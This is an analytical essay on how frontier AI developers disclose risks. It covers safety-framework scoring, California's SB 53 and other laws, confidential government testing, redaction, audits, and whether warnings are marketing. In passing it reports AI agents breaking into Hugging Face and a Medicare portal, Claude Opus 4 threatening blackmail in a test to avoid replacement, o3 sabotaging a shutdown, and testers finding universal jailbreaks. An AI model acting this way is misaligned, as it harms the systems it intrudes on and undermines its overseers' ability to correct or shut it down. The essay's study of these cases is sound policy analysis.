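Every company scored below 25 per cent on stating how much risk it would accept. Most made almost no commitment to look for unforeseen dangers. Frameworks often used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for big decisions like pausing development. Several companies measured their risks against their competitors', which could let them all lower their standards.

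Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a low score partly reflects how young the industry is. SaferAI also based its criteria on a risk management scheme that one of its staff had helped propose, and a company could reasonably prefer another. But the complaint about vague wording doesn't depend on the scoring, because an outsider can't tell whether a company has kept a promise to do something "as appropriate".

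Neither set of scores measures whether anyone was safer. Stelling and colleagues checked whether a framework contained a commitment, not how good it was or whether the company kept it. A company could earn full marks for describing how it monitors AI agents and then run tests with the monitors off, as OpenAI did before the attack on Hugging Face.

### Models that developers use themselves

The companies that make the most capable models use some of them internally to write code, generate training data and help with AI research. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) argue that outsiders know too little about this use. They propose a list of disclosures but don't score any company. The list covers any model that a company uses for sensitive internal tasks, even if customers can use it too.

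They would start with four questions:

- Which worrying behaviours does the company watch for, and what will it do if it sees them?
- How do the internal models' abilities differ from those of the public ones?
- What safeguards apply to the internal models?
- What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how?

The last question is the most useful because its answer includes a number. If a company reported that experts had reviewed 90 per cent of changes in one quarter and 40 per cent in the next, a reader would learn more than from several pages on its commitment to oversight. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies might give this figure only to regulators, since it could reveal gaps in oversight. They want new reports every 90 days, or sooner if something important changes.

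Companies already publish some of this information. Anthropic disclosed that it had tested Mythos Preview's alignment for 24 hours before letting staff use it widely, and OpenAI has described how it monitors its internal coding agents. Publishing more detail carries risks. A company that reveals it has moved much of its computing power to internal research may prompt its rivals to do the same, and a description of a monitor could help an attacker, or the monitored model itself, evade it. Charnock and colleagues therefore propose that companies publish summaries and give the details to regulators and trusted testers.

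They admit that readers can't verify such a report without access to the models. They also think companies have little incentive to mislead, because a written record could embarrass those companies later. This seems optimistic, because a misleading record can embarrass a company only if somebody finds out the truth.

### Late and missing system cards

In 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, and Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing the results of its safety tests. The publication Transformer noted that Google had promised the Biden White House it would publish reports on all significant new models, though some people argued that the promise set no deadline. During those weeks, nobody outside Google could tell whether the company had tested the model, and any defender who needed to prepare would have lost that time.

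California has since made some late reports illegal. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires developers to publish a report on a new frontier model, or a substantially modified version of an old one, no later than the day they deploy it. AGORA, an archive of AI laws, reproduces the text in *California SB 53* (2025).

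A developer could still skip a report in some cases. The act applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, so a model trained with less needs no report, however well it performs. Each large developer also explains in its own framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial enough to require a report.

The required report can also be very short, probably no more than two pages. It must give the developer's website, a way to contact the company, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses, and any general restrictions. A company with revenue above $500 million must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and explain how far outside evaluators took part.

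The largest companies published much more than that in at least some cases in 2026. OpenAI released a system card with its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, and Anthropic published a 244-page card for Mythos Preview. California would probably have required Anthropic to publish a report, though not one that long, because its partners were using Mythos Preview to search their own software. Under the act, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model.

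### Who has to be told in California

SB 53 makes some documents public and keeps others confidential.

| Information | Recipient | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The public | Review at least once a year, and publish major changes, with reasons, within 30 days |
| Report on a model | The public | By the day of deployment |
| Summary of catastrophic risks from internal use | California's Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company sets |
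| Critical safety incident | The Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days of discovery |
| Incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | An appropriate authority, such as the police | Within 24 hours of discovery |
| Anonymised summary of incidents | The governor and legislature | Every year from 2027 |

The duty to explain changes addresses one of Stelling and colleagues' complaints. They found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification, which made it hard to tell whether a company was sensibly revising its commitments or backing away from them.

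Nobody can get the incident reports through a public records request. The state may pass them to legislators, the governor, the federal government and other agencies, but CalMatters (2025) reports that even legislators may get redacted versions. Secrecy probably makes companies describe faults more frankly, because rivals and customers can't read the reports, and it hides any details that an attacker could copy. But the yearly summary won't identify companies, so it will put little pressure on any of them.

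The act's definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. Loss of control of a model or theft of its weights counts only if it causes death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the act defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Without any of these harms, an incident counts if a model deceives its developer to escape its controls, the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and the developer wasn't running a test designed to provoke it.

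OpenAI's agents physically hurt nobody when they broke into Hugging Face, so a duty to report would depend on that last category, and lawyers could dispute whether the break-in fits it. The break-in at Australia's Medicare portal fits even less well. If it did count, SB 53 would have required OpenAI to tell an office in California within 15 days, but not to tell Australia.

SB 53 requires developers to report the worst incidents to a government office, but it does much less for the owner of a computer that a model has broken into. This gap is serious because the best evidence that disclosure protects people comes from cases where defenders received a warning and then fixed the problem.

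As the Medicare case showed, a deadline doesn't help until the company notices the incident. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI asked the state in August 2026 to require companies to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing. OpenAI had lobbied against the law a year earlier. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, warned that such rules could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors that can't afford to comply, though he thought the rules might be needed anyway. Both could be true, but given the facts of 2026, the proposal is good.

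### New York, Illinois and the European Union

California's approach has spread. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws in California, New York and Illinois that combine transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around published frameworks, even though the federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI.

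New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like SB 53, it requires large developers to publish a framework that covers the risks of internal use and to send the state confidential summaries of those risks every quarter. New York gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. Illinois also requires audits, which neither California's law nor the published scores provide.

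The European Union relies more on its regulator to read what companies disclose. Its AI Act puts legal duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks, and a company can show that it complies by signing a code of practice. Signatories give their frameworks and model reports to the EU's AI Office. The reports must describe how the company has used the model and expects to use it, including to build or check other models. Signatories must also report serious incidents, including those inside the company, within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity.

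The public gets less information under the code. Signatories have to publish only summaries, and only when needed to assess or reduce the risks. They can remove details that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. These limits may matter less to defenders than whether the AI Office passes on what it learns. The Commission refused to say when OpenAI reported the German wiki incident, which suggests that outsiders may find it hard to judge whether the office does so.

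Other American rules cover a few more cases. CNA explains that a publicly traded company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding it matters to investors. All 50 states require notice when certain kinds of personal data leak. A model that tries to deceive its testers in a laboratory, without stealing data or costing anyone money, may trigger none of these rules.

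### Enforcement so far

California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation, and only the attorney general can sue, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. For the smallest company the penalty can apply to, one with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum fine for one violation is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue, and the bad publicity would probably do more harm.

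The first public test of California's law came in February 2026. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a watchdog called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework with GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model a high cybersecurity risk, and its framework required special safeguards to stop models with that rating from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project saw no sign that OpenAI had put these safeguards in place.

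OpenAI replied that the safeguards were needed only for a model that could also work independently for long periods, and that this one couldn't. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intent in the system card. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode read the same documents and didn't find them ambiguous. OpenAI also admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-term independence and relied on substitute tests. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led the benchmarks for working independently.

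The Midas Project could make its accusation only because OpenAI had published both the framework and the rating, so disclosure gave outsiders something to check. But it is unclear what the check achieved. The attorney general's office wouldn't confirm or deny that it was investigating, and Nolan reported no change to the model.

The dispute also shows a weakness in requiring companies to follow their own frameworks. A precise promise is easier to break than a vague one, so a cautious lawyer will recommend the vague one. SB 53 lists the subjects a framework must cover but lets the company decide what to promise about each.

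In September the attorney general, Rob Bonta, said his office was looking at the Hugging Face incident and called AI safety "a top priority", according to TheWrap's *Rob Bonta*. Neither case seems to have led to a lawsuit under SB 53 so far. A confidential investigation could be under way, and ten months isn't long for a new law, but companies don't yet know how strictly California will apply it.

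The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation predicted part of this problem in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025). It argued that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, and that enforcement would depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The Codex case began with similar suspicions from a watchdog.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, is more hopeful. Its lead writer, Scott Singer, also worked on the California report that inspired SB 53. It proposes that companies design their own precautions, because they have most of the expertise, and that government bodies check their claims. The resulting evidence should then help legislators write better rules.

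A year after SB 53 passed, Singer and his co-authors were still discussing which companies the rules should cover, how detailed frameworks should be, and how officials should sort incident reports. They also want California to expand its capacity to test models and to make sure the government hears enough about serious incidents. So far, the state has done more to set up a system that relies on developers' disclosures than to set up ways of verifying them.

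### The White House's confidential tests

The federal government has chosen a more secretive system. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The White House finished a framework for testing those models by the beginning of August. Semafor reported that the White House had discussed the framework with OpenAI and Anthropic but didn't plan to publish the details. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, the framework was still unpublished in September and had no release date.

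The process is voluntary. Neither the government nor a company has to publish the results of a test, or even reveal that a test took place. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model and found the process "productive". The public knows that the government looked at Astra because Altman mentioned it, but it doesn't know what standard the model had to meet or whether it met that standard.

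There is a reasonable case for some secrecy. A government that learns early about a model's hacking abilities can strengthen its own systems, and it may want to hide the abilities and its defences from other countries. Semafor's columnist also argued that there was little to hide yet, because the science of testing AI is about as mature as aviation was in the 1920s. On this view, the test is mainly meant to give the government a head start, and nobody should treat it as a certificate of safety.

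Critics reply that governments don't use secret standards to approve medicines or test cars. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, asked the White House to release the framework, and one of the group's staff said the public had a right to know how the government interpreted the law. Without seeing the framework, outside scientists can't point out a bad test, and voters can't tell whether the government is asking for too little.

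The critics have the better argument about the framework itself. Tests are usually kept secret so that those taking them can't prepare, but the White House had discussed this one with two of the companies being tested. The head start depends on keeping results secret, and the government could do that while publishing the standards and a list of participating companies. It might still need to withhold a few test questions, such as tasks related to biological weapons.

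Secrecy is also hard to reconcile with the idea that the tests protect people outside government. A hospital can't prepare for a danger that only the White House knows about. The hospital might not need the public report if officials warned it privately, but nobody can check that they would if the framework is unpublished.

### Who decides what to redact

Redaction can address the worry that disclosure helps attackers. A company can report that its model designs working exploits without publishing the exploits. SB 53 lets developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, the company's cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law.

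The company decides what to redact, but embarrassment isn't a permitted reason. The company must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the full version for five years. The full document should therefore still exist if the attorney general later investigates, which gives companies some reason to redact honestly.

Sometimes the same fact is both dangerous and embarrassing. Suppose a company discovers that nobody is monitoring some of its most capable agents. Publishing this before fixing it could help a thief or a hostile insider, so the company has a good security reason to redact it. The company would also want to redact it to avoid embarrassment. A reader who sees a redaction labelled "cybersecurity" can't tell which motive came first, and the company may not know either.

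Omission may be a bigger problem than redaction because it is easier. SB 53 requires only summaries of risk assessments, and the company decides what goes into them. It can leave out a result without redacting anything or explaining why. If the company never ran a test, there is even less evidence that something is missing.

The act bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A summary that omitted the worst result might break that rule, unless the company had acted reasonably and in good faith. But to prove a violation, someone would have to learn what the company had left out, most likely from an employee.

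Redaction can therefore keep technical details from attackers, but even a strict rule about it wouldn't reach the omissions.

### What an outside auditor could add

An auditor with access to the company could compare the published summary with the full results to find omissions and bad redactions. The auditor could then tell the public whether the summary was fair, without revealing anything an attacker could use. Greenblatt's proposal for independent review of redactions is similar, but an auditor who looked only at the redacted passages would miss tests the company never mentioned.

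Auditors could also look for problems that the company hasn't found, and there is good evidence that this works. Charnock and colleagues describe how Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers access to unreleased versions of their safety filters. The testers found ways around the filters, including universal jailbreaks, which defeat a model's safeguards on almost any request. The companies used the findings to strengthen the filters. At Anthropic, a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor the company's own AI agents and found several new weaknesses.

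In the first case, outsiders found a fault and the developers then improved a safeguard, which is what supporters of outside checking need to show. But the testers had private access, and a member of the public couldn't have found those jailbreaks even by reading every system card.

Outside testers' access to models varies widely. In the earlier paper on outside testing, Charnock and colleagues note that two organisations, Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute, got less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. They sort access into three levels. At the lowest, testers can question the model but learn little about how the company built or tested it. At the middle level, they can see some of the model's internal workings and get substantial information from the company. At the highest, they can examine the whole model, retrain it, and see comprehensive records.

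The lowest level of access might be enough for a small update, but probably not for a much more capable model. Giving testers more time and information also protects the company from false alarms, because they can repeat a surprising result before announcing it. The EU's code calls for "appropriate" access without defining what that means in practice, so companies and testers still have to negotiate it.

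Independence is a harder problem, because few people know enough to do this work and the companies want to hire them. Kevin Klyman, who worked on *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), left for Google after the team had finalised the scores. One member of the Carnegie report's writing group now works at Anthropic, and one of the report's advisers works at OpenAI. Another member joined the California office that receives the incident reports, which may help that office understand them. None of these moves is evidence that anyone did dishonest work. An audit law could still require auditors to wait a year or two before joining a company they have inspected.

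Auditors will also need more specific commitments to check companies against. With full access, an auditor in the Codex dispute could have found out which safeguards OpenAI had switched on and how well its substitute tests measured independence. But the auditor couldn't have said whether OpenAI had broken its framework until somebody decided what the framework meant. Under SB 53, settling the meaning might take a lawsuit. A company could prevent most such disputes by stating in advance which test result will trigger which safeguard.

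## Whether disclosure serves the developer's reputation

The law lets companies decide much of what they publish, and the largest sometimes publish far more than it requires. Critics think they do this because it's good for business. Some say that a frightening warning advertises the model, others that candour makes a company look better than its rivals, and others that companies support disclosure rules to avoid stricter ones.

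### Fear as a sales pitch

Serazio (2026), a communication professor, makes the mildest version of the advertising charge in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*. He argues that companies hoping for trillion-dollar stock-market listings need investors to believe their technology is the most powerful in history. Saying that a technology could kill everyone makes it sound powerful. Serazio accepts that the risks may be real and that the people issuing warnings may not intend them as advertising. His version of the charge is hard to disprove, because any honest warning about a capable model would fit it.

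In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, written for the campaign group Pull The Plug, Jones (2026) calls the warnings "criti-hype", meaning exaggerated self-criticism that promotes a product. He says that none of the feared dangers, including loss of control, has occurred, although he was writing in October 2026, three months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

In The Straits Times' *AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*, Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson suggests how a warning might win people over. She cites studies going back to the 1940s which found that speakers are more persuasive when they admit weaknesses in their own argument, especially to educated or sceptical listeners. But those findings concern weaknesses in an argument, so they may not apply to a developer's admission that its product could shut down a power grid.

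The warnings may also be bad advertising. Fast Company's *AI's got a brand problem. The CEOs aren't helping* cites an NBC poll from March 2026 in which 57 per cent of respondents said AI's risks weren't worth its potential benefits. The poll can't show that warnings caused this opinion, since people also worry about their jobs and about cheating in schools. Both sides could be right, because the same warning may persuade investors that the technology is powerful and voters that it is dangerous.

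### Looking safer than the competition

Global Situation Room's *Project Glasswing is a Calculated Move to Preserve Anthropic’s Reputation* makes the second charge, though mostly as a compliment. Global Situation Room is a public relations firm, so it has a reason to think communication matters. It thinks Anthropic wants to be the only AI company people trust, and it advises rivals to talk loudly about their own precautions to reduce Anthropic's "trust advantage".

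The firm also points out that the public would blame Anthropic if someone used Mythos Preview to cut off a city's water. Preventing such an attack would therefore protect both Anthropic's reputation and the public.

Anthropic hopes that its rivals will compete on safety. Michael Gerstenhaber, who led product work on its AI platform, said in May 2025 that the company published its safety standards partly to put pressure on other developers, and called this a "race to the top". The public benefits from Anthropic's concern for its reputation if rivals respond with better safeguards, but not if they follow the public relations firm's advice and only talk more about safety.

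### Asking for mild rules

The regulatory charge comes in two opposing versions. In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay calling AI a "real and mysterious creature". 404 Media reports that he wanted companies to be open about what they were building and to listen to people's concerns. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was the White House's AI adviser, responded that Anthropic was pursuing "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He blamed the company for state laws that he said were hurting startups.

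Regulatory capture occurs when an industry comes to dominate the officials who are supposed to oversee it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI is especially vulnerable to capture because the technology changes quickly, companies know much more about it than officials do, and a few companies hold most of the resources. Companies that call for rules often help write them, and the rules may then keep competitors out.

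SB 53 is a poor example of such a rule, because its heaviest duties apply only to large companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told KQED that he liked this limit and didn't want to "even just be accused of stifling competition". Clark called Sacks's attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. The investor Reid Hoffman defended Anthropic as "one of the good guys", though Fortune (2025) notes that his firm has invested in the company.

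The opposite complaint is that companies back disclosure rules because they require so little. In 2023 Stanford CRFM, which produces the transparency index, warned that some interest groups were promoting transparency as "light-touch" regulation, and that transparency was no substitute for real changes in what companies do. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it praised the bill for requiring disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" in SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. Scott Wiener, the senator behind both bills, said SB 53 moved away from liability and toward transparency, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Backs SB 53*.

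Anthropic did prefer the milder kind of law. Amodei said this was because AI changes so fast that precise tests written into a law would soon be out of date, which is a reasonable concern. Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 also can't have displaced the stricter bill, because Newsom had already vetoed it and the likely alternative by then was no law.

In September 2026, Conrad Stosz, who used to lead the US government's centre for testing AI, made the more worrying complaint that AI companies want to write their own audit criteria and choose their own auditors rather than face more government oversight. *Anthropic, OpenAI cảnh báo rủi ro AI và thúc đẩy kiểm soát*, an article in the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Quảng Ninh, reports his view. A company that sets its own criteria and picks its own auditor is unlikely to fail an audit.

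### GPT-2 and the model "too dangerous to release"

Critics who call the warnings marketing often start with GPT-2, a model OpenAI trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. OpenAI announced the model on 14 February 2019. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company said it was withholding the full model because of "concerns about malicious applications" and called the decision an experiment in responsible disclosure.

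OpenAI feared that people would use models like GPT-2 to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text in bulk. It published a much smaller version of GPT-2 and some code for running it, but not the training data, the training code or the full model's weights. The Next Web quotes Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, as admitting that the company wasn't sure the decision was right.

Newspapers and websites used stronger words than OpenAI did. Their headlines turned a cautious experiment into a claim that the model was too dangerous to release. *Scientists have made an AI that they think is too dangerous* (Robitzski, 2019) is typical. OpenAI bears some responsibility for the excitement because it had contacted journalists about the announcement.

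OpenAI then released the model in stages. The February version had 124 million parameters, 8 per cent of the full model's 1,558 million. A version about a quarter of the full size followed in May, and one with 774 million parameters, about half the full size, followed in August. The company said in its six-month update that evidence of misuse could still change its plans. It released the full model in November.

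Olson writes that nothing happened after that except greater curiosity about OpenAI's work. The absence of harm during the staged release proves little, because no harm would have occurred whether the alarm was false or the precaution worked. But no disaster followed even once anyone could download the full model, so OpenAI probably overestimated the danger of GPT-2 itself. That doesn't show OpenAI was insincere. According to MIT Technology Review, OpenAI reported that the staged release and its work with outside researchers had helped it anticipate malicious uses, though this is the company's assessment of its own experiment.

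In *Be skeptical of OpenAI's rogue hacker agent story* (July 2026), Thickstun cited GPT-2 as a reason to doubt OpenAI's account of the attack on Hugging Face. He argued that when OpenAI says AI is dangerous, investors hear that it is powerful. GPT-2 is a poor precedent, because this time there was a victim, Hugging Face, which had reported the attack before OpenAI did.

### The blackmail test

Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 is harder for the advertising theory to explain, because it made the model look untrustworthy. *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know* (Goldman, 2025) describes how Anthropic's researchers placed the model in an invented company and let it read the company's emails. The model learned from the emails that a newer AI system was about to replace it and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an affair. When the researchers prompted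 it to consider the long-term consequences for itself, the model frequently threatened to reveal the affair if the engineer went ahead.

The researchers had designed the scenario so that the model had to either accept being replaced or use manipulation. The test therefore showed what the model might do when it had no other way to avoid replacement, but did not measure how often it would blackmail anyone in ordinary use. Anthropic published the result in a 120-page system card in May 2025 and launched the model with stricter protections than it had used for any earlier model.

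News outlets ran headlines saying that the model "resorted to blackmail" and "will scheme". Another test in the same card, in which the model reported its users to the authorities for unethical conduct, caused a backlash on social media. Some people said the results made them distrust both the model and Anthropic. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, said that only a small minority, specialists like him, needed the information. Other people saw the headlines, mostly without being told that the company in the blackmail test and its emails were fictional.

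Ten months later Willison (2026) posted a remark that a member of Anthropic's alignment-science team had made to the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus. The team member said the point of the exercise was "to have something to describe to policymakers", with results "visceral enough to land with people" who had never thought about the risk.

This supports part of the critics' case, since at least one person on the team saw the test as a tool of persuasion. Researchers who want a vivid result may keep adjusting a scenario until they get one, so the result may be unreliable as a measurement. But the aim was to persuade people that AI is dangerous, and a company trying to sell an office assistant wouldn't normally tell customers that the product might blackmail them. The demonstration is still useful as long as the audience knows how the researchers chose the scenario.

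### The charge against the Mythos announcement

The charge of marketing came up again in April 2026 with Mythos Preview. Sam Altman called Anthropic's decision to restrict the model "fear-based marketing", but OpenAI soon released its own security tool and restricted access to it too. Either OpenAI had come to see the danger or it thought restricting access was good marketing. Olson complained about Anthropic's slick video and noted that the company was preparing to sell shares, though she found its evidence unsettling and admitted she couldn't judge the warning without access to the model. Malik made a similar criticism of the project's name.

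The timing wasn't entirely Anthropic's choice. According to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, the company had accidentally leaked a draft blog post about the model two weeks earlier, so some people already knew that it existed and that Anthropic thought it posed serious cybersecurity risks.

Platformer's columnist, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, asked outside experts whether the announcement was hype. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, called the project "a big deal, and really necessary". He worked for a security company that could benefit from greater worry about hacking, but most experts on the subject have a similar conflict of interest. Forrester's *Project Glasswing: The 10 Consequences Nobody’s Writing About Yet* treated the announcement as legitimate because Anthropic and its partners had backed it with evidence. Later results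 from Mozilla and the UK's AI Security Institute also supported the claim that the model was unusually capable.

Forrester's analysts, who advise businesses on technology, also concluded that Anthropic had become the most important partner for every security company, at least until a comparable model appeared. So the announcement could be both broadly accurate and very good for Anthropic. Withholding the model and giving partners free use of it cost Anthropic money, but some of them would presumably become paying customers.

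### When silence looks like bad news

If candour is good for business, companies might disclose enough without a law requiring it. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued that this could happen even when the news is bad.

Suppose companies' safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, each company knows its own score, and customers can verify any score a company publishes. Customers assume that a silent company has the average score of all the silent ones. If every company keeps quiet, that average is 50, so every company above 50 gains by publishing. The remaining companies then average 25, which gives those above 25 a reason to publish too. This continues until every company except the worst has a reason to publish, so customers are right to treat silence as a sign of poor safety.

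The result changes if publishing has a cost, such as legal fees or bad headlines. Let c be that cost in points on the same scale, and let t be the score at which a company doesn't care whether it publishes. Silent companies score between 0 and t, so they average t/2. At the threshold the two choices are worth the same:

t − c = t/2, so t = 2c.

If the cost is 10 points, every company below 20 stays silent. If it reaches 50, nobody publishes.

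Companies also benefit more from silence when customers don't notice it. Suppose publishing is free, but half of customers assume a silent company scores 50. Customers then value a silent company at t/4 + 25 on average. Setting this equal to t, the score below which companies stay silent, gives a threshold of about 33, so the worst third of companies can hide their scores.

The argument fails completely if customers can't check what companies publish, because the worst company can then claim a score of 100 like everyone else. As Cotra complained, AI developers' claims about loss of control are often close to uncheckable. The argument also assumes that every company knows its score. A developer that never ran a test has nothing to report, and one that got a bad result can pretend it never ran the test.

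Among large companies, disclosure of AI risks seems far from common enough for silence to look suspicious. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, found that most don't publicly acknowledge any. With so few reporting, outsiders can't tell whether a silent company is careful or careless. The study concludes that companies that disclose get little credit and may attract criticism. Most of the companies studied use AI rather than develop frontier models, but AI developers also scored poorly on the transparency index.

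### How candour gets punished

A developer that designs harsher tests will find worse behaviour, and readers who compare headlines will think its model is worse. This happened to some extent in May 2025. While people were calling Claude a blackmailer, Palisade Research, an outside group, reported that OpenAI's o3 model had sabotaged a shutdown mechanism even when told to allow the shutdown. Readers would have been wrong to feel reassured by the lack of blackmail headlines about o3.

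*Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (2023) describes a similar problem with algorithms that may discriminate. People disagree about what fairness means, so a company can't satisfy everyone and may protect itself from accusations by releasing as little information as possible.

Goldman worried that the backlash over Opus 4 would make other developers less open. She mentioned that OpenAI had skipped a system card and Google had published one late, but both happened before the backlash, so it can't have caused them. OpenAI also launched a website with its safety test results the same month as the backlash. Her prediction is plausible, but these examples don't confirm it.

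A law that makes every developer publish the same kinds of results would reduce the penalty for disclosing first. Independent verification, which Bommasani and colleagues recommend, would also bring the market closer to the one Grossman and Milgrom described.

### What warnings do to public trust

Experiments on AI warnings have mostly tested labels and prompts inside chatbots. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), participants talked to a flattering chatbot with either no label or a banner saying that the system was AI, that it was sycophantic, or that it was sycophantic and this could affect them.

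The plain AI label made no detectable difference. The label warning of sycophancy lowered moral trust in the chatbot by 0.18 standard deviations and trust in its performance by 0.11. These effects are small. If the scores follow a normal curve, a random person who saw no label would show more moral trust than a random person who saw the warning about 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The labels had little effect on whether people followed the chatbot's advice.

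*Safety Nudges* (2026) tested real-time warnings about risks in a chatbot's answers over two weeks. Participants became more cautious about particular answers, but overall trust in chatbots barely changed among the 45 people in that comparison. The researchers suggest that people may have understood the trust question differently in the second week.

A label that interrupts a conversation isn't much like a developer's announcement that its new model can break into computers. A better experiment would randomly assign people to read such an announcement, an ordinary product announcement or nothing, and then measure their trust in the company.

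An experiment on warnings could use the questions in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), which cover how far people trust AI companies, whether they believe developers put safety over profits, and whether they believe developers can control all their models. The survey averages the answers, scoring "no" as 1, "not sure" as 4 and "yes" as 7 on the last two questions, but the experiment should report them separately. Someone who reads about the blackmail test might move from "not sure" to "yes" on whether Anthropic puts safety over profits, and from "not sure" to "no" on whether it can control its models. These changes would cancel out in the average.

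### Judging a disclosure without reading minds

A company can publish for selfish reasons and still protect people. The flaws that Mozilla fixed in Firefox would still be fixed if Anthropic had started Project Glasswing only to impress investors. A sincere report can also fail to protect people, as Anthropic's November 2025 report on a spying campaign may have done by giving security teams too little to search for. Readers can rarely establish a company's motive, but they can examine what it disclosed.

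| Disclosure | Could outsiders check it? | What did it cost the company? | Did it include embarrassing results? | Did it come first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, February 2019 | Only on a much smaller model | A delayed release and some ridicule | Few | Yes |
| Blackmail test, May 2025 | Partly, by running similar tests on the public model | Bad headlines and some users' trust | Yes | Yes |
| Mythos announcement, April 2026 | Partly, through patched flaws and private testers | Lost sales and free use of the model | Few, since the flaws were in other people's software | Mostly, after a leak |
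| OpenAI's report on Hugging Face, August 2026 | Partly, through METR and Redwood | Embarrassment | Yes, including missed warnings | No |

The kind of bad news a company discloses matters as much as the amount. A company that only wanted to advertise would announce that its model can hack anything, but it would not admit that it had left its monitors off. OpenAI's August report therefore looks less like advertising than its GPT-2 announcement did, even though the victim had already made the attack public.

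Cost is a weaker sign than it looks, because outsiders rarely know what a company expects to gain in return. Embarrassing results can mislead too. If Olson is right that admitting weaknesses wins people over, a clever company will admit a few small ones. A result that a competent stranger can reproduce is much harder to fake, so a reader with time to check for only one of these signs should choose that one.
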